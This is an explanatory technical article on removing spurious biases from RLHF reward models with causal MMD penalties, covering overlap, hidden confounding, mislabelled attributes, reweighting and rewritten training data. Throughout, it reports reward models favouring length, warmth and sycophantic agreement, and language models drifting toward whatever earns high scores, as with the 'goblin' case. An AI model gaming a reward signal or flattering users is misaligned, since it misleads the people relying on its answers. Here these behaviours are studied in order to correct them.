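# Overlap, hidden confounding and measurement error in causal debiasing of reward models

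## How a causal penalty removes a bias from a reward model, and what it assumes

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers fit it to human judgements, then use it to train a language model, making high-scoring responses more likely and the rest less likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls a crucial tool for building the latest machine learning systems.

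Reward models also learn unintended biases. Many score responses higher for being long, warm in tone or in agreement with the user, and a language model trained on those scores shifts toward the same traits. Causal debiasing tries to remove such a bias by adding a causal penalty to the reward model's training loss. The penalty grows when the score varies with a named attribute. It is simple to implement, but whether it removes the bias without also removing something useful depends on assumptions about the training data that the loss does not test.

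### From preference pairs to a score

Raters usually choose between two responses to the same prompt rather than grade each on an absolute scale. The preference label records that choice. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. The reward model's score should track quality, but the training set doesn't record quality directly, so the labels are the only evidence of it.

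To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a rater picks one response over another depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model. A gap of zero means a coin flip, and a gap of about 1.39 means that the higher-scoring response wins 80% of the time. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss:

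$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss depends only on reward differences between responses to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. Responses to two different prompts can therefore both score 3 without being equally good, which complicates any penalty that pools scores across prompts.

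The loss also doesn't depend on why the rater chose as they did. Using any feature of the text that helps predict the choice, such as a correct proof or a friendly opening line, lowers the loss, and the reward model combines all these features into a single score.

That number is then used to train the language model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual objective as the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The divergence term slows this movement whether it is towards better answers or towards whatever else earns a high score.

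OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal that favored particular words. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced this to a signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them. The Nerdy setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". During training, creature words also became more frequent in samples without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. Creature words are a spurious attribute, meaning a property of a response that should not change its score.

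More familiar attributes cause more trouble because they are harder to spot and remove. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a standard benchmark, and found biases of length, overconfidence and sycophancy in all five. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise answer correctly, the model scored the wrong answer highest in roughly 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. An older model rewarded padding, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, penalised long correct answers and scored short wrong ones higher. Discouraging an attribute therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will be unaffected by it, and a developer needs to define what "unaffected" means in order to aim for it.

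### Counterfactual invariance

Equal average scores for warm and neutral responses would be a poor definition. Warm responses might simply be better in a given dataset, and then a score that ignored tone completely would still come out higher for them. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the goal by a what-if question. Let $Z$ be the attribute and $X$ the text, and write $X(z)$ for the text that would have existed had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ then requires a predictor $f$ to return the same output for every such version of the text:

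$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for every pair of values } z, z', \text{ almost everywhere}$$

("Almost everywhere" permits exceptions of probability zero.) For a reward model, $X$ is the prompt together with the response. An invariant reward model gives a warm answer to a tax question the same score it would give the same answer in a neutral tone, with the same facts and mistakes. The condition applies to each response separately, so a bonus on some responses violates it even if a deduction on others cancels the bonus on average.

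Someone has to decide whether the attribute is spurious, and Veitch and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst, based on the application. Whether tone is spurious is debatable. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that warmth was neither uniformly helpful nor uniformly harmful, and that its effects varied with the task, the model and the training method. A team might well want the reward model to count warmth for a bereavement service but not for a tax assistant.

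Ordinary data cannot show whether a reward model meets the definition, because the dataset contains the warm answer somebody wrote but no neutral version of it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same obstacle for raters, since labels exist only for the responses a person actually saw. Statisticians call this the fundamental challenge of causal inference. One can try to create the missing version, but Wang and colleagues consider this very hard even for length, where a response of length 100 must be turned into the response of length 50 that would otherwise have been written. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write approximate counterfactuals, and it needs additional pairs labelled as ties because editing one attribute can accidentally change others.

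The penalty approach gives up on the twin and enforces something that invariance would imply. Veitch and colleagues split the text, in principle, into the part that $Z$ influences and the part that it does not. An invariant predictor can use only the latter. If that part is statistically independent of $Z$ in the data, then so is anything computed from it, the score included:

$$f(X) \perp Z$$

This condition concerns observed scores, so anyone with attribute labels can test it by comparing the scores of warm and neutral responses. Under other causal structures, invariance instead implies $f(X) \perp Z \mid L$, which is independence among responses with the same preference label $L$. In either case, a score can satisfy the condition without being invariant.

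### A thousand responses

Suppose a developer has 500 preference pairs (1,000 responses), each with one warm response and one neutral one. Raters chose the warm response in 400 pairs. The developer labels each chosen response good and each rejected one bad. This is a simplification, because raters only judge which response in a pair is better, and both may be bad.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
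| Warm | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Neutral | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The proportions match those in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy dataset, where the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%.

Suppose a reward model has learned only to detect warmth. It ranks 400 of the 500 pairs correctly. If it scores warm responses 1.39 above neutral ones, its Bradley–Terry loss is 0.50, against 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. Tone is much easier to detect than whether a tax answer is right, so a model could well learn this shortcut early in training. Even a model that has learned something about quality can lower its loss further by adding a bonus for warmth wherever it is unsure.

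### The penalised loss

Wang and colleagues train the reward model on the sum of the old loss and a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + \lambda \sum_{m,\,m' \in [M]} \mathrm{MMD}\big(p_m(r),\; p_{m'}(r)\big)$$

The index $m$ runs over $M$ bins of the attribute. In the example, tone has two bins, warm and neutral. For a continuous attribute such as length, the developer divides the range into intervals, and Wang and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30. The distribution of scores among the responses in bin $m$ is $p_m(r)$. The sum compares every pair of bins and is zero when the scores have the same distribution in all of them.

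The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. The MMD is the largest difference, over a fixed class of smooth functions of the score, between a function's average on the warm responses and its average on the neutral ones. With a rich enough class, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Comparing only mean scores would take less computation but would miss many differences between the distributions. If every warm response scored 5, while half the neutral ones scored 0 and half scored 10, the means would be equal even though the score depended heavily on tone.

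The weight $\lambda$ sets how much training prioritises equalising the bins over predicting the raters' choices. At zero, the result is the ordinary reward model. At very high values, training favours a constant score, which reduces the penalty to zero but is useless. In one of Veitch and colleagues' text-classification experiments, an over-regularised classifier collapsed in this way and gave the same answer to every input. There is no standard value for $\lambda$. For length, Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100. A value chosen for one binning also doesn't carry over to another, because the formula adds up pairs of bins without averaging them. Ten bins make 45 distinct pairs and thirty make 435, so the same $\lambda$ can make the penalty nearly ten times as strong.

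More bins also mean fewer responses in each. Veitch and colleagues compute the penalty separately on each minibatch, the small sample of data used for one training step. With the batches of 128 pairs that Wang and colleagues used for length, thirty equally full bins would each hold eight or nine responses, which is not many for estimating a distribution.

The loss above contains the marginal penalty, which compares scores across attribute levels over all responses. (Wang and colleagues call it "unconditional".) For an attribute with two levels it comes down to one comparison:

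$$\text{marginal} = \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid Z{=}0),\; P(r \mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

The conditional penalty makes the comparison separately within the rejected responses ($L=0$) and the chosen ones ($L=1$) and adds the results:

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{\ell \in \{0,1\}} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r \mid Z{=}0, L{=}\ell),\; P(r \mid Z{=}1, L{=}\ell)\big)$$

The two penalties can differ sharply on the thousand responses. An ideal score would be 1 for every good response and 0 for every bad one, whatever its tone. Warm responses would then average 0.8 and neutral ones 0.2, because more of the warm ones are good. The marginal penalty penalizes that gap, so training will push to shrink it even though tone played no part in the score. The conditional penalty is zero, since good responses score 1 and bad ones score 0 in either tone. A score that depends only on warmth incurs both penalties in full. The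 conditional penalty is not always safer, because which one is right depends on how tone and label came to be associated.

Veitch and colleagues chose the MMD for concreteness and note that any technique for enforcing the independence would work in principle. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead uses adversarial training to remove reward-predictive information from the part of the model's internal representation meant to hold non-causal features. The MMD penalty also extends to direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues apply the penalty in this setting to the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to a response.

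All of these methods work on the attributes the developer names. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to watch the unnamed ones too. In its experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers as intended but also made them overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### What has to be true of the data

The penalty uses only a score, an attribute label and a preference label. Equal scores across the attribute mean what the developer intends only if three assumptions hold.

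Overlap means that both good and bad responses occur at every level of the attribute. This rules out a dataset in which tone and quality can't be told apart. If the raters had chosen the warm response in all 500 pairs, the conditional penalty would have no neutral chosen responses to compare with the warm ones, and the marginal penalty would penalize the same reward gap that separates good responses from bad ones.

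The penalty assumes no hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded common cause distorts the relation between the attribute, the quality of the responses and the raters' choices. If this assumption fails, the penalty can treat a real difference in quality as a bias. For example, if the more careful writers in a dataset also write more warmly, warm responses deserve higher scores on average, and forcing the average scores of warm and other responses together discards some of the raters' information about quality. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. Not every hidden cause does such damage, and the marginal penalty is partly designed to handle one kind, a common cause of the attribute and the label.

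The penalty assumes that the attribute value recorded for each response is the true one. If it isn't, the penalty can equalise the wrong groups. Reading 100,000 responses for tone is impractical, so the label usually comes from a classifier, a rule or a word list, and the penalty acts on that proxy label. If a word list catches "Great question!" but misses subtler warmth, the subtler warmth can keep much of its extra reward even when the penalty is small. The remaining effect of true tone on the score is residual bias, and the training loss does not measure it.

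## Checking that good and bad responses exist at every level of the attribute

Overlap is the easiest of the three assumptions to check, because it mostly involves counting responses. But the developer needs to know which responses to count, and whether a zero in the table occurred by chance or because of how the dataset was built.

### The formal condition

Veitch and colleagues state overlap as one condition of a theorem about classifiers that predict a label from a text. The attribute $Z$ and the label $L$ must take separate values rather than a continuous range, and for every combination $(z,\ell)$:

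$$P(z,\ell) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(z,\ell') > 0 \ \text{ for some } \ell' \neq \ell$$

With two labels, this condition matches the earlier definition of overlap, except that it ignores tones that never occur. A dataset of only warm responses passes if some are good and some are bad, although a penalty would require responses in another tone for comparison. The condition also requires only that good and bad responses exist at each tone that occurs, so one bad warm response in a million is enough.

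If overlap and the theorem's other conditions hold, the best counterfactually invariant predictor is also the minimax predictor, the one with the smallest worst-case loss over a family of datasets. These datasets share a causal structure and the same overall proportion of each label, but the association between attribute and label varies. So if the link between tone and quality might change after training, ignoring tone is the safest choice.

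The theorem also requires the association to be purely spurious. Given the attribute and the part of the text it does not influence, the rest of the text must add no information about the label. This condition would fail if enthusiasm led a reviewer to write in more useful detail, and an invariant predictor would then discard that detail too. The theorem is about an ideal predictor of labels for single texts. A reward model trained on pairs with a penalty only approximates such a predictor, so I would not read the theorem as a guarantee for any particular reward model.

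The proof considers a predictor that uses tone and beats the invariant one on the training data. It lists the combinations on which this predictor wins, such as warm and good, and swaps the label in each, so that warm and good becomes warm and bad. Overlap ensures that the swapped combinations occur in the training data, so one can select examples to build a dataset on which the predictor loses. If the training data has no warm bad responses, this dataset can't be built. The predictor can still fail in practice, though, because the language model being trained can start producing warm bad responses even if the dataset has none.

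### From literal texts to features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar begin with a much stronger requirement, positivity over literal texts, which means that every combination of a prompt and two responses must have a non-zero chance of appearing in the data. No realistic process for collecting preferences comes close to meeting this requirement.

The problem is worse for an attribute of the text itself. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) considers how an email's politeness affects the time it takes to get a reply. The text determines the tone, so given an email's whole text, the probability that it is polite is either 0 or 1. Adjusting for the whole text to hold the rest of the email fixed therefore leaves no rude email with the same words to compare with a polite one.

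The way out is to move from words to features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume latent sufficiency, meaning that some smaller set of underlying features carries everything in the texts that affects the preference. They then need only latent positivity. Writing $\phi$ for those features:

$$P(\phi = v) > 0 \quad \text{for every combination of feature values } v$$

The data must then contain some warm, wrong answers, but it doesn't need every possible warm, wrong answer about capital gains tax. Gui and Veitch similarly train a model to keep the information in the text that matters for the outcome and drop what only reveals the tone. Overlap can hold for this reduced representation even though it fails for the full text.

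Latent positivity still requires more than the condition in Veitch and colleagues' theorem, which involves one attribute and one label. With ten yes/no features, for example, all 1,024 combinations must be possible. The assumption supports the broader aim of predicting preferences for texts unlike any in the training set. But nobody observes the full list of latent features, so in practice developers can check only the ones they have thought to name.

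### What a missing combination costs

In the case where raters chose the warm response in all 500 pairs, every chosen response is warm and every rejected one is neutral. A score with the same distribution for warm and neutral responses therefore also has the same distribution for chosen and rejected ones.

When chosen and rejected responses have the same score distribution, the average score gap between them is zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of that gap, so its average can't fall below 0.69, the loss when each response is given a 50% chance of being preferred. A score could still rank most pairs correctly by getting the others wrong by wide margins, but its loss would be higher than that of a constant score. With the marginal penalty fully enforced, training therefore minimizes the loss by giving both responses in every pair the same score.

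The conditional penalty fails in the opposite direction. Each of its two comparisons has an empty group, so neither is defined. Code that skips empty groups will return a penalty of zero for any score, including one that measures only warmth and ranks all 500 pairs correctly. The developer would see zero penalty and perfect accuracy even though none of the bias had been removed.

A single missing combination can do a lot of damage too. Suppose that graders judge 1,000 responses one at a time, rather than in pairs, and find no good neutral ones:

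| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Neutral | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Let a yes/no score approve a share $q$ of the warm responses. If it is independent of warmth, it must approve the same share of the neutral ones. In the best case, every warm response it approves is good, which is possible as long as $q$ is no more than 0.8. The number of correct verdicts is then:

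$$\underbrace{500q + 100}_{\text{warm}} + \underbrace{500(1-q)}_{\text{neutral}} = 600$$

For each good warm response that the score marks as good, it also marks one bad neutral response as good. Above 0.8, the total falls. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 60%, which is also the accuracy of calling every response bad. The score may still separate good from bad responses within the warm group, but this does not raise overall accuracy above 60%.

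Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a yes/no prediction is independent of group membership, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive cases. Here 80% of warm responses are good and none of the neutral ones are, so the error rates add up to at least 80%. If the groups are the same size, the average error rate is at least 40%.

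The same rule applies when overlap holds. In the earlier dataset, where 80% of warm and 20% of neutral responses were good, an independent score can be at most 70% accurate. A constant verdict is only 50% accurate there, so an independent score can still be worth having. The accuracy lost to the marginal penalty rises steadily with the difference between the two shares of good responses, so a developer should look at that difference as well as at any zeros.

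The dataset has no good neutral responses, so the conditional penalty can compare warm and neutral responses only among the bad ones, of which 100 are warm and 500 are neutral. This comparison will detect a bonus that the reward model adds equally to every warm response. It includes no good responses, so the penalty can miss a bonus that goes only to warm responses that also look competent.

### Missing by design or by chance

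Epidemiologists face the same question when every patient of some type in a study received the treatment. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two possible explanations. The first is that such patients could not have gone untreated. The effect of treatment on them is then not identifiable, and a larger sample from the same population will not help. The second is that they could have gone untreated but none in the sample did, which is an estimation problem that more data can ease.

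We can't tell from the table alone which explanation is right; we need to know how the data arose. In Zivich and colleagues' example, all 15 people in one category received the treatment. There may have been a rule that everyone in that category must be treated. But if each person instead had a 1% chance of not being treated, all 15 would still receive the treatment about 86% of the time.

The developer of a reward model often has that knowledge. If the good responses all came from a strong model prompted to be friendly and the bad ones from a weak model without that prompt, the pipeline cannot produce a good neutral response, however many examples it generates. If raters instead judged a mixed pool in which good neutral responses were merely rare, a large enough sample would include some. If none of 500 neutral responses sampled from that pool are good, the 95% upper confidence bound on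 the rate of good responses among neutral ones is about 0.6%.

Thin overlap also causes trouble during training, because the penalty is computed on one minibatch at a time, and many minibatches can fail the check even when the whole dataset passes. If a combination makes up 1% of responses, a batch of 1,024, the size Veitch and colleagues used, contains about ten examples of it. A batch of 128 pairs, or 256 responses, contains two or three on average, and about 8% of such batches contain none.

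More data makes the comparison possible, but does not by itself stop a reward model from using the attribute. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses direct preference optimisation for log-linear models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. It assumes that score differences are small and finds the weights that training would reach with unlimited data. Spurious features generally keep some weight, either because chosen responses have more of the feature on average or because the feature is correlated with something that does matter and picks up part of its weight. Both causes depend on the distribution of the data rather than on the number of examples. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) concludes that collecting more comparisons from the same distribution does not remove the reliance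 on spurious features.

However, if raters chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the relevant features alone, and the reward model could represent those features perfectly, the two effects would cancel and the spurious weight would vanish with enough data. Real raters and reward models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

### The UltraFeedback experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, to test how reducing overlap affects a reward model. GPT-4 rated the dataset's 255,864 responses on four criteria, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used two of these criteria, truthfulness and instruction-following, as stand-ins for latent features.

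For each pair of responses, the experimenters calculated the difference in truthfulness scores and the difference in instruction-following scores. In the original dataset these differences have a correlation of 0.63, so the more truthful response usually also follows instructions better. The experimenters built training sets of 15,000 pairs with correlations ranging from 0 to 0.9 and trained a Bradley–Terry reward model without a causal penalty on each. They then measured accuracy on pairs with the familiar correlation and on pairs with a correlation of −0.8, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

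| Correlation in training | Accuracy, familiar correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points on reversed pairs but barely moved on familiar pairs, so a developer who tested only on held-out data from the same source would have seen little change.

The correlation explains only part of the 9.8-point gap at 0.9, because the gap is already 4.8 points at a correlation of 0. Conflicting pairs may be harder to judge. Both features count towards the reward, so when they point in opposite directions, the two responses may be almost equally good. If so, roughly half of the gap at 0.9 comes from harder test pairs.

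Overlap was thin at 0.9 but not absent. If the two differences follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, the share of pairs in which they conflict is:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The share of conflicting pairs is 50% at a correlation $\rho$ of 0, about 28% at 0.63, the correlation in UltraFeedback, and 14% at 0.9. These figures are approximate because GPT-4's ratings are not normally distributed, but they suggest that even the most correlated training set held some 2,000 conflicting pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore treat the loss of accuracy as a statistical difficulty, not a failure of identifiability.

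The experiment is evidence that a reward model generalises worse as two features become harder to tell apart. It is weaker evidence about debiasing, since neither feature was spurious. The 0.63 may also be somewhat inflated, because one grader supplied both scores and a good overall impression could have raised them together.

### Checking a dataset

The basic check is a cross-tabulation like the ones above, with a row for each level of the attribute and a column for each grade of quality. The developer looks for empty cells, cells too small to fill a minibatch, and large differences between rows in the share of good responses.

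A continuous attribute such as length needs bins here too. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* plots average reward against length using quantile buckets, which each hold about the same number of responses. The plot covers only chosen responses, but an overlap check also needs the rejected ones. Wide bins can hide a gap. For example, in a bin from 300 to 2,000 words, every good response might be longer than 1,500 words and every bad one shorter than 500. Narrow bins can be empty by chance. Trying at least two widths helps show whether a conclusion depends on the choice, which would be a reason to distrust it.

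The table also needs to be split by prompt type. Suppose half of the prompts are about bereavement, where all the good answers are warm and all the bad ones neutral, and half are about tax, where the reverse is true. The pooled table shows an even mix of good and bad responses at both levels of tone, even though tone perfectly predicts quality within each prompt type. A reward model could then learn to reward warmth for bereavement and neutrality for tax, without assessing the content, and incur no marginal penalty.

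Because reward models learn from comparisons, the developer should also check how often the better response in a pair has less of the attribute. A table of single responses can miss a problem that this check would find. Suppose a 100-word answer beats a 50-word answer to one prompt, and a 200-word answer beats a 100-word answer to another. The table would show both good and bad answers at 100 words, even though the longer answer won both times.

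*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of count for 2,500 pairs from the Skywork dataset, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. When only one response had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time and chose the other response 34.5% of the time. For jargon, the split was 54.4% to 45.6%. Neither attribute is close to an overlap failure. Even so, reward models trained on Skywork disagreed with the human majority on more than half of a set of test pairs that differed mainly in jargon. A reward model can therefore still need a correction when its training data pass the check, and passing means that the data could support one.

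In some human data, preferred and rejected responses also seem to overlap substantially in how much they agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses were only modestly more agreeable than the alternatives across three datasets. In one of them, Community Alignment, people chose among four responses and picked the single most agreeable one only 5.3% of the time. A signal favouring sycophancy appeared only in particular mixtures of claims, users and annotation instructions, which is another reason to check subsets separately.

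All of these counts rely on preference labels, which the attribute can sway. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), five crowd-workers judged each pair of sycophantic and truthful responses to a user's misconception. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Asking for narrower ratings may not solve this, since *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) raises the possibility that annotators are more likely to accept a claim as true when it is stated assertively.

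Labels swayed by warmth can make the check wrong in either direction. If raters pick every warm response, including the bad ones, the table will show no bad warm responses even though the data contain some. If no warm response is good but raters approve some anyway, the table will wrongly look complete. The conditional penalty would then run without an error, but it would compare groups labeled good that have no real overlap in quality.

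The developer therefore needs a second table, built from a smaller sample whose quality is judged independently of the preference labels, for example by checking answers against a reference solution. The label table shows whether the penalty has groups to compare, but it takes the judged sample to check whether the labels in those groups reflect quality. A hundred responses drawn at random from each level of the attribute is a reasonable start. If none of the hundred neutral responses is good, the true share of good responses among neutral ones is probably below 3%, and the developer will have to check whether the pipeline could have produced any.

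## Filling gaps in the data by reweighting, collection and rewriting

When a cell in the table of tone and quality has only a few responses, the developer can often give them more weight instead of collecting new data. If the cell is empty, the developer has to either add new responses or make a narrower claim about what the penalty achieves.

### Making rare responses count for more

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) combines weights with an MMD penalty to train image classifiers. A network that should recognise water birds may learn to recognise water instead, because most of its training photographs of water birds have water in the background. The background is the spurious attribute, as tone is for a reward model. The method assumes that background and bird type are associated in the data but that neither causes the other.

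Each example with label $y$ and attribute value $v$ gets the weight

$$u(y,v) = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

Each example's weight is how often its combination of label and attribute would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it does occur. Weighted averages over the data then match those of a dataset in which label and attribute are independent. Training minimises the weighted prediction loss plus a weighted marginal penalty.

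In the earlier dataset of 1,000 responses, half are good and half are warm, so independence would put a quarter of them in each cell:

| | Responses | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, good | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Warm, bad | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Neutral, good | 100 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Neutral, bad | 400 | 0.625 | 250 |

The weights remove the conflict that capped accuracy at 70% under the marginal penalty, because after weighting, half of the responses in each tone count as good. A score that rates every response correctly therefore has the same weighted distribution in both tones, and the penalty is zero. The weights also remove the benefit of the shortcut, since a score based only on warmth ranks just half of the weighted pairs correctly, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the bonus for warmth is zero.

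Makar and colleagues weight single examples, but a reward model learns from pairs. The difference doesn't matter in this dataset because the two responses in a pair always have the same weight, which is 0.625 if the raters chose the warm one and 2.5 if they chose the neutral one. In a dataset where some pairs contain two warm responses, the weights within a pair can differ, so the developer would have to give each pair a single weight, for example based on whether the chosen response is the warmer of the two.

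With unlimited data, the penalty would be redundant because the weights already remove the association. In a finite sample, weighted estimates vary a lot, and the penalty reduces this variance by ruling out predictors that use the attribute. Without the weights, the penalty can exclude the best invariant predictor. Makar and colleagues prove that this happens for linear models when the label and attribute are associated and the unweighted MMD is forced below a certain positive value.

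They tested the combination on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. One test set kept this association and another removed it. The results are areas under the ROC curve, the probability that a patient with pneumonia scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is chance:

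| Training method | Association kept | Association removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and marginal penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined method did best once the association was gone, but it still lost 0.10, so it probably still relied somewhat on sex. The conditional penalty is also valid in this setting. Makar and colleagues suspect it did worse because it splits each batch into smaller groups, which makes the estimates unstable.

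The experiment also used an unusual rule for choosing a model. The experimenters first discarded every model whose penalty on held-out data differed significantly from zero, because a penalty can be close to zero on the training data but larger on new data. They then picked the most accurate of the remaining models. Reward model developers can copy this rule with little extra work.

### What the weights cost

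A weighted dataset holds less information than its size suggests, because a few responses dominate it. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{\sum_i u_i^2}$$

If half of the responses are good, half are warm, and a share $p$ of the warm ones are good, this comes to $4p(1-p)n$. For 1,000 responses:

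| Good share among warm / neutral | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 95% / 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 99% / 1% | 50 | 40 |

Even an effective sample size of 40 may overstate how much usable data the last row has. Ten responses there carry half of the total weight, so one labelling mistake among them affects 5% of the loss. Makar and colleagues' bound on finite-sample error also depends on how the weight is spread. Its main term grows with the mean squared weight, which is the actual sample size divided by the effective one.

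Weights cannot fill an empty cell, so the method requires overlap, which means that every combination that would occur under independence must also occur in the data. Otherwise the formula divides by zero. In the earlier table with no good neutral responses, the other three cells get weights of 0.5, 3 and 0.6, and the weighted counts add up to 800 rather than 1,000. The missing 200 is the weight that good neutral responses should have carried. An average weight below 1 is therefore a quick sign of an empty cell.

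Weights also can't correct preference labels that warmth has swayed, because they balance the labels rather than quality itself.

### Narrowing the claim

A developer who can't fill a gap in the data can limit the claim to cases the data cover. Economists do this when a study has too few comparable treated and untreated people. They estimate the effect only on those for whom the data allow a comparison, rather than on everyone. *Moving the Goalposts*, a 2006 paper by Crump, Hotz, Imbens and Mitnik, covers this approach, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite it in their discussion of limited overlap.

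Suppose a dataset has answers of 50 to 2,000 words, but only the range from 150 to 600 words contains both good and bad answers. The developer can apply the length penalty within that range and, for answers of those lengths only, claim that the score does not depend on length.

This takes almost no effort, but the claim stops applying as soon as the language model writes longer answers, which training may well push it to do. If every answer over 600 words in the dataset is good, the Bradley–Terry loss still trains the reward model to favour very long answers, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. Dropping the pairs with those answers removes that training signal, but the reward model then has to extrapolate when it scores long answers. Either way, the developer should cap the length of the language model's responses during training, or at least count how many fall outside the range.

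Narrowing works less well for an attribute with only two levels. Suppose tone is either warm or neutral, and no neutral response is good. Only the warm responses then include both good and bad ones, and restricting the data to them leaves nothing to compare them with. The developer can still narrow by prompt type, for example by claiming that tone doesn't affect the score on tax questions and making no claim about bereavement.

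### Collecting the missing combinations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want developers to control the features of responses deliberately rather than rely on passively collected data. In passive collection, users write prompts, a language model answers, and the dataset contains whatever combinations of features come up. For instance, few answers will be both complete and succinct, because completeness usually takes elaboration.

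Their case study used a public dataset in which raters judged one set of prompts for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and added synthetic labels for the missing combinations. When trained only on the original combinations, all three reward model designs scored just under 55% on the missing ones. Accuracy on the missing combinations rose as the training data included more of them.

To fill gaps in the data on tone, a developer could have a strong and a weak language model each answer every prompt twice, once warmly and once neutrally. The data would then probably include good neutral responses, but this isn't guaranteed, because raters still decide which answers are better.

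Adding a small number of well-chosen responses can greatly increase the effective sample size. In the 99/1 dataset, adding 95 good neutral responses and 95 bad warm ones raises it from 40 to about 670. Adding 190 responses from the original source instead would raise it only to 47.

The new responses should come from the same writers or models as the old ones. If a new contractor writes all the good neutral answers, the reward model can learn to recognise the contractor's habits. The table of tone and quality will then look complete even though the data contain a new shortcut.

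### Writing the missing responses with a language model

A language model can also rewrite an existing response into the missing one. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared rewriting with reweighting on the same training examples in four open-weight language models. Rewriting shifted behaviours such as declining to answer more strongly and more persistently. The paper did not test reward models, but a faulty rewrite could plausibly influence them as much as a sound one would.

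The developer has to decide what label the new pair gets. Moya and colleagues propose ties: two responses of equal quality that differ in the spurious attribute. A neutral rewrite of a warm tax answer, with the same facts and mistakes, would form a tie with the original. If $m$ is the difference between their scores, the loss on the tie and its slope are

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

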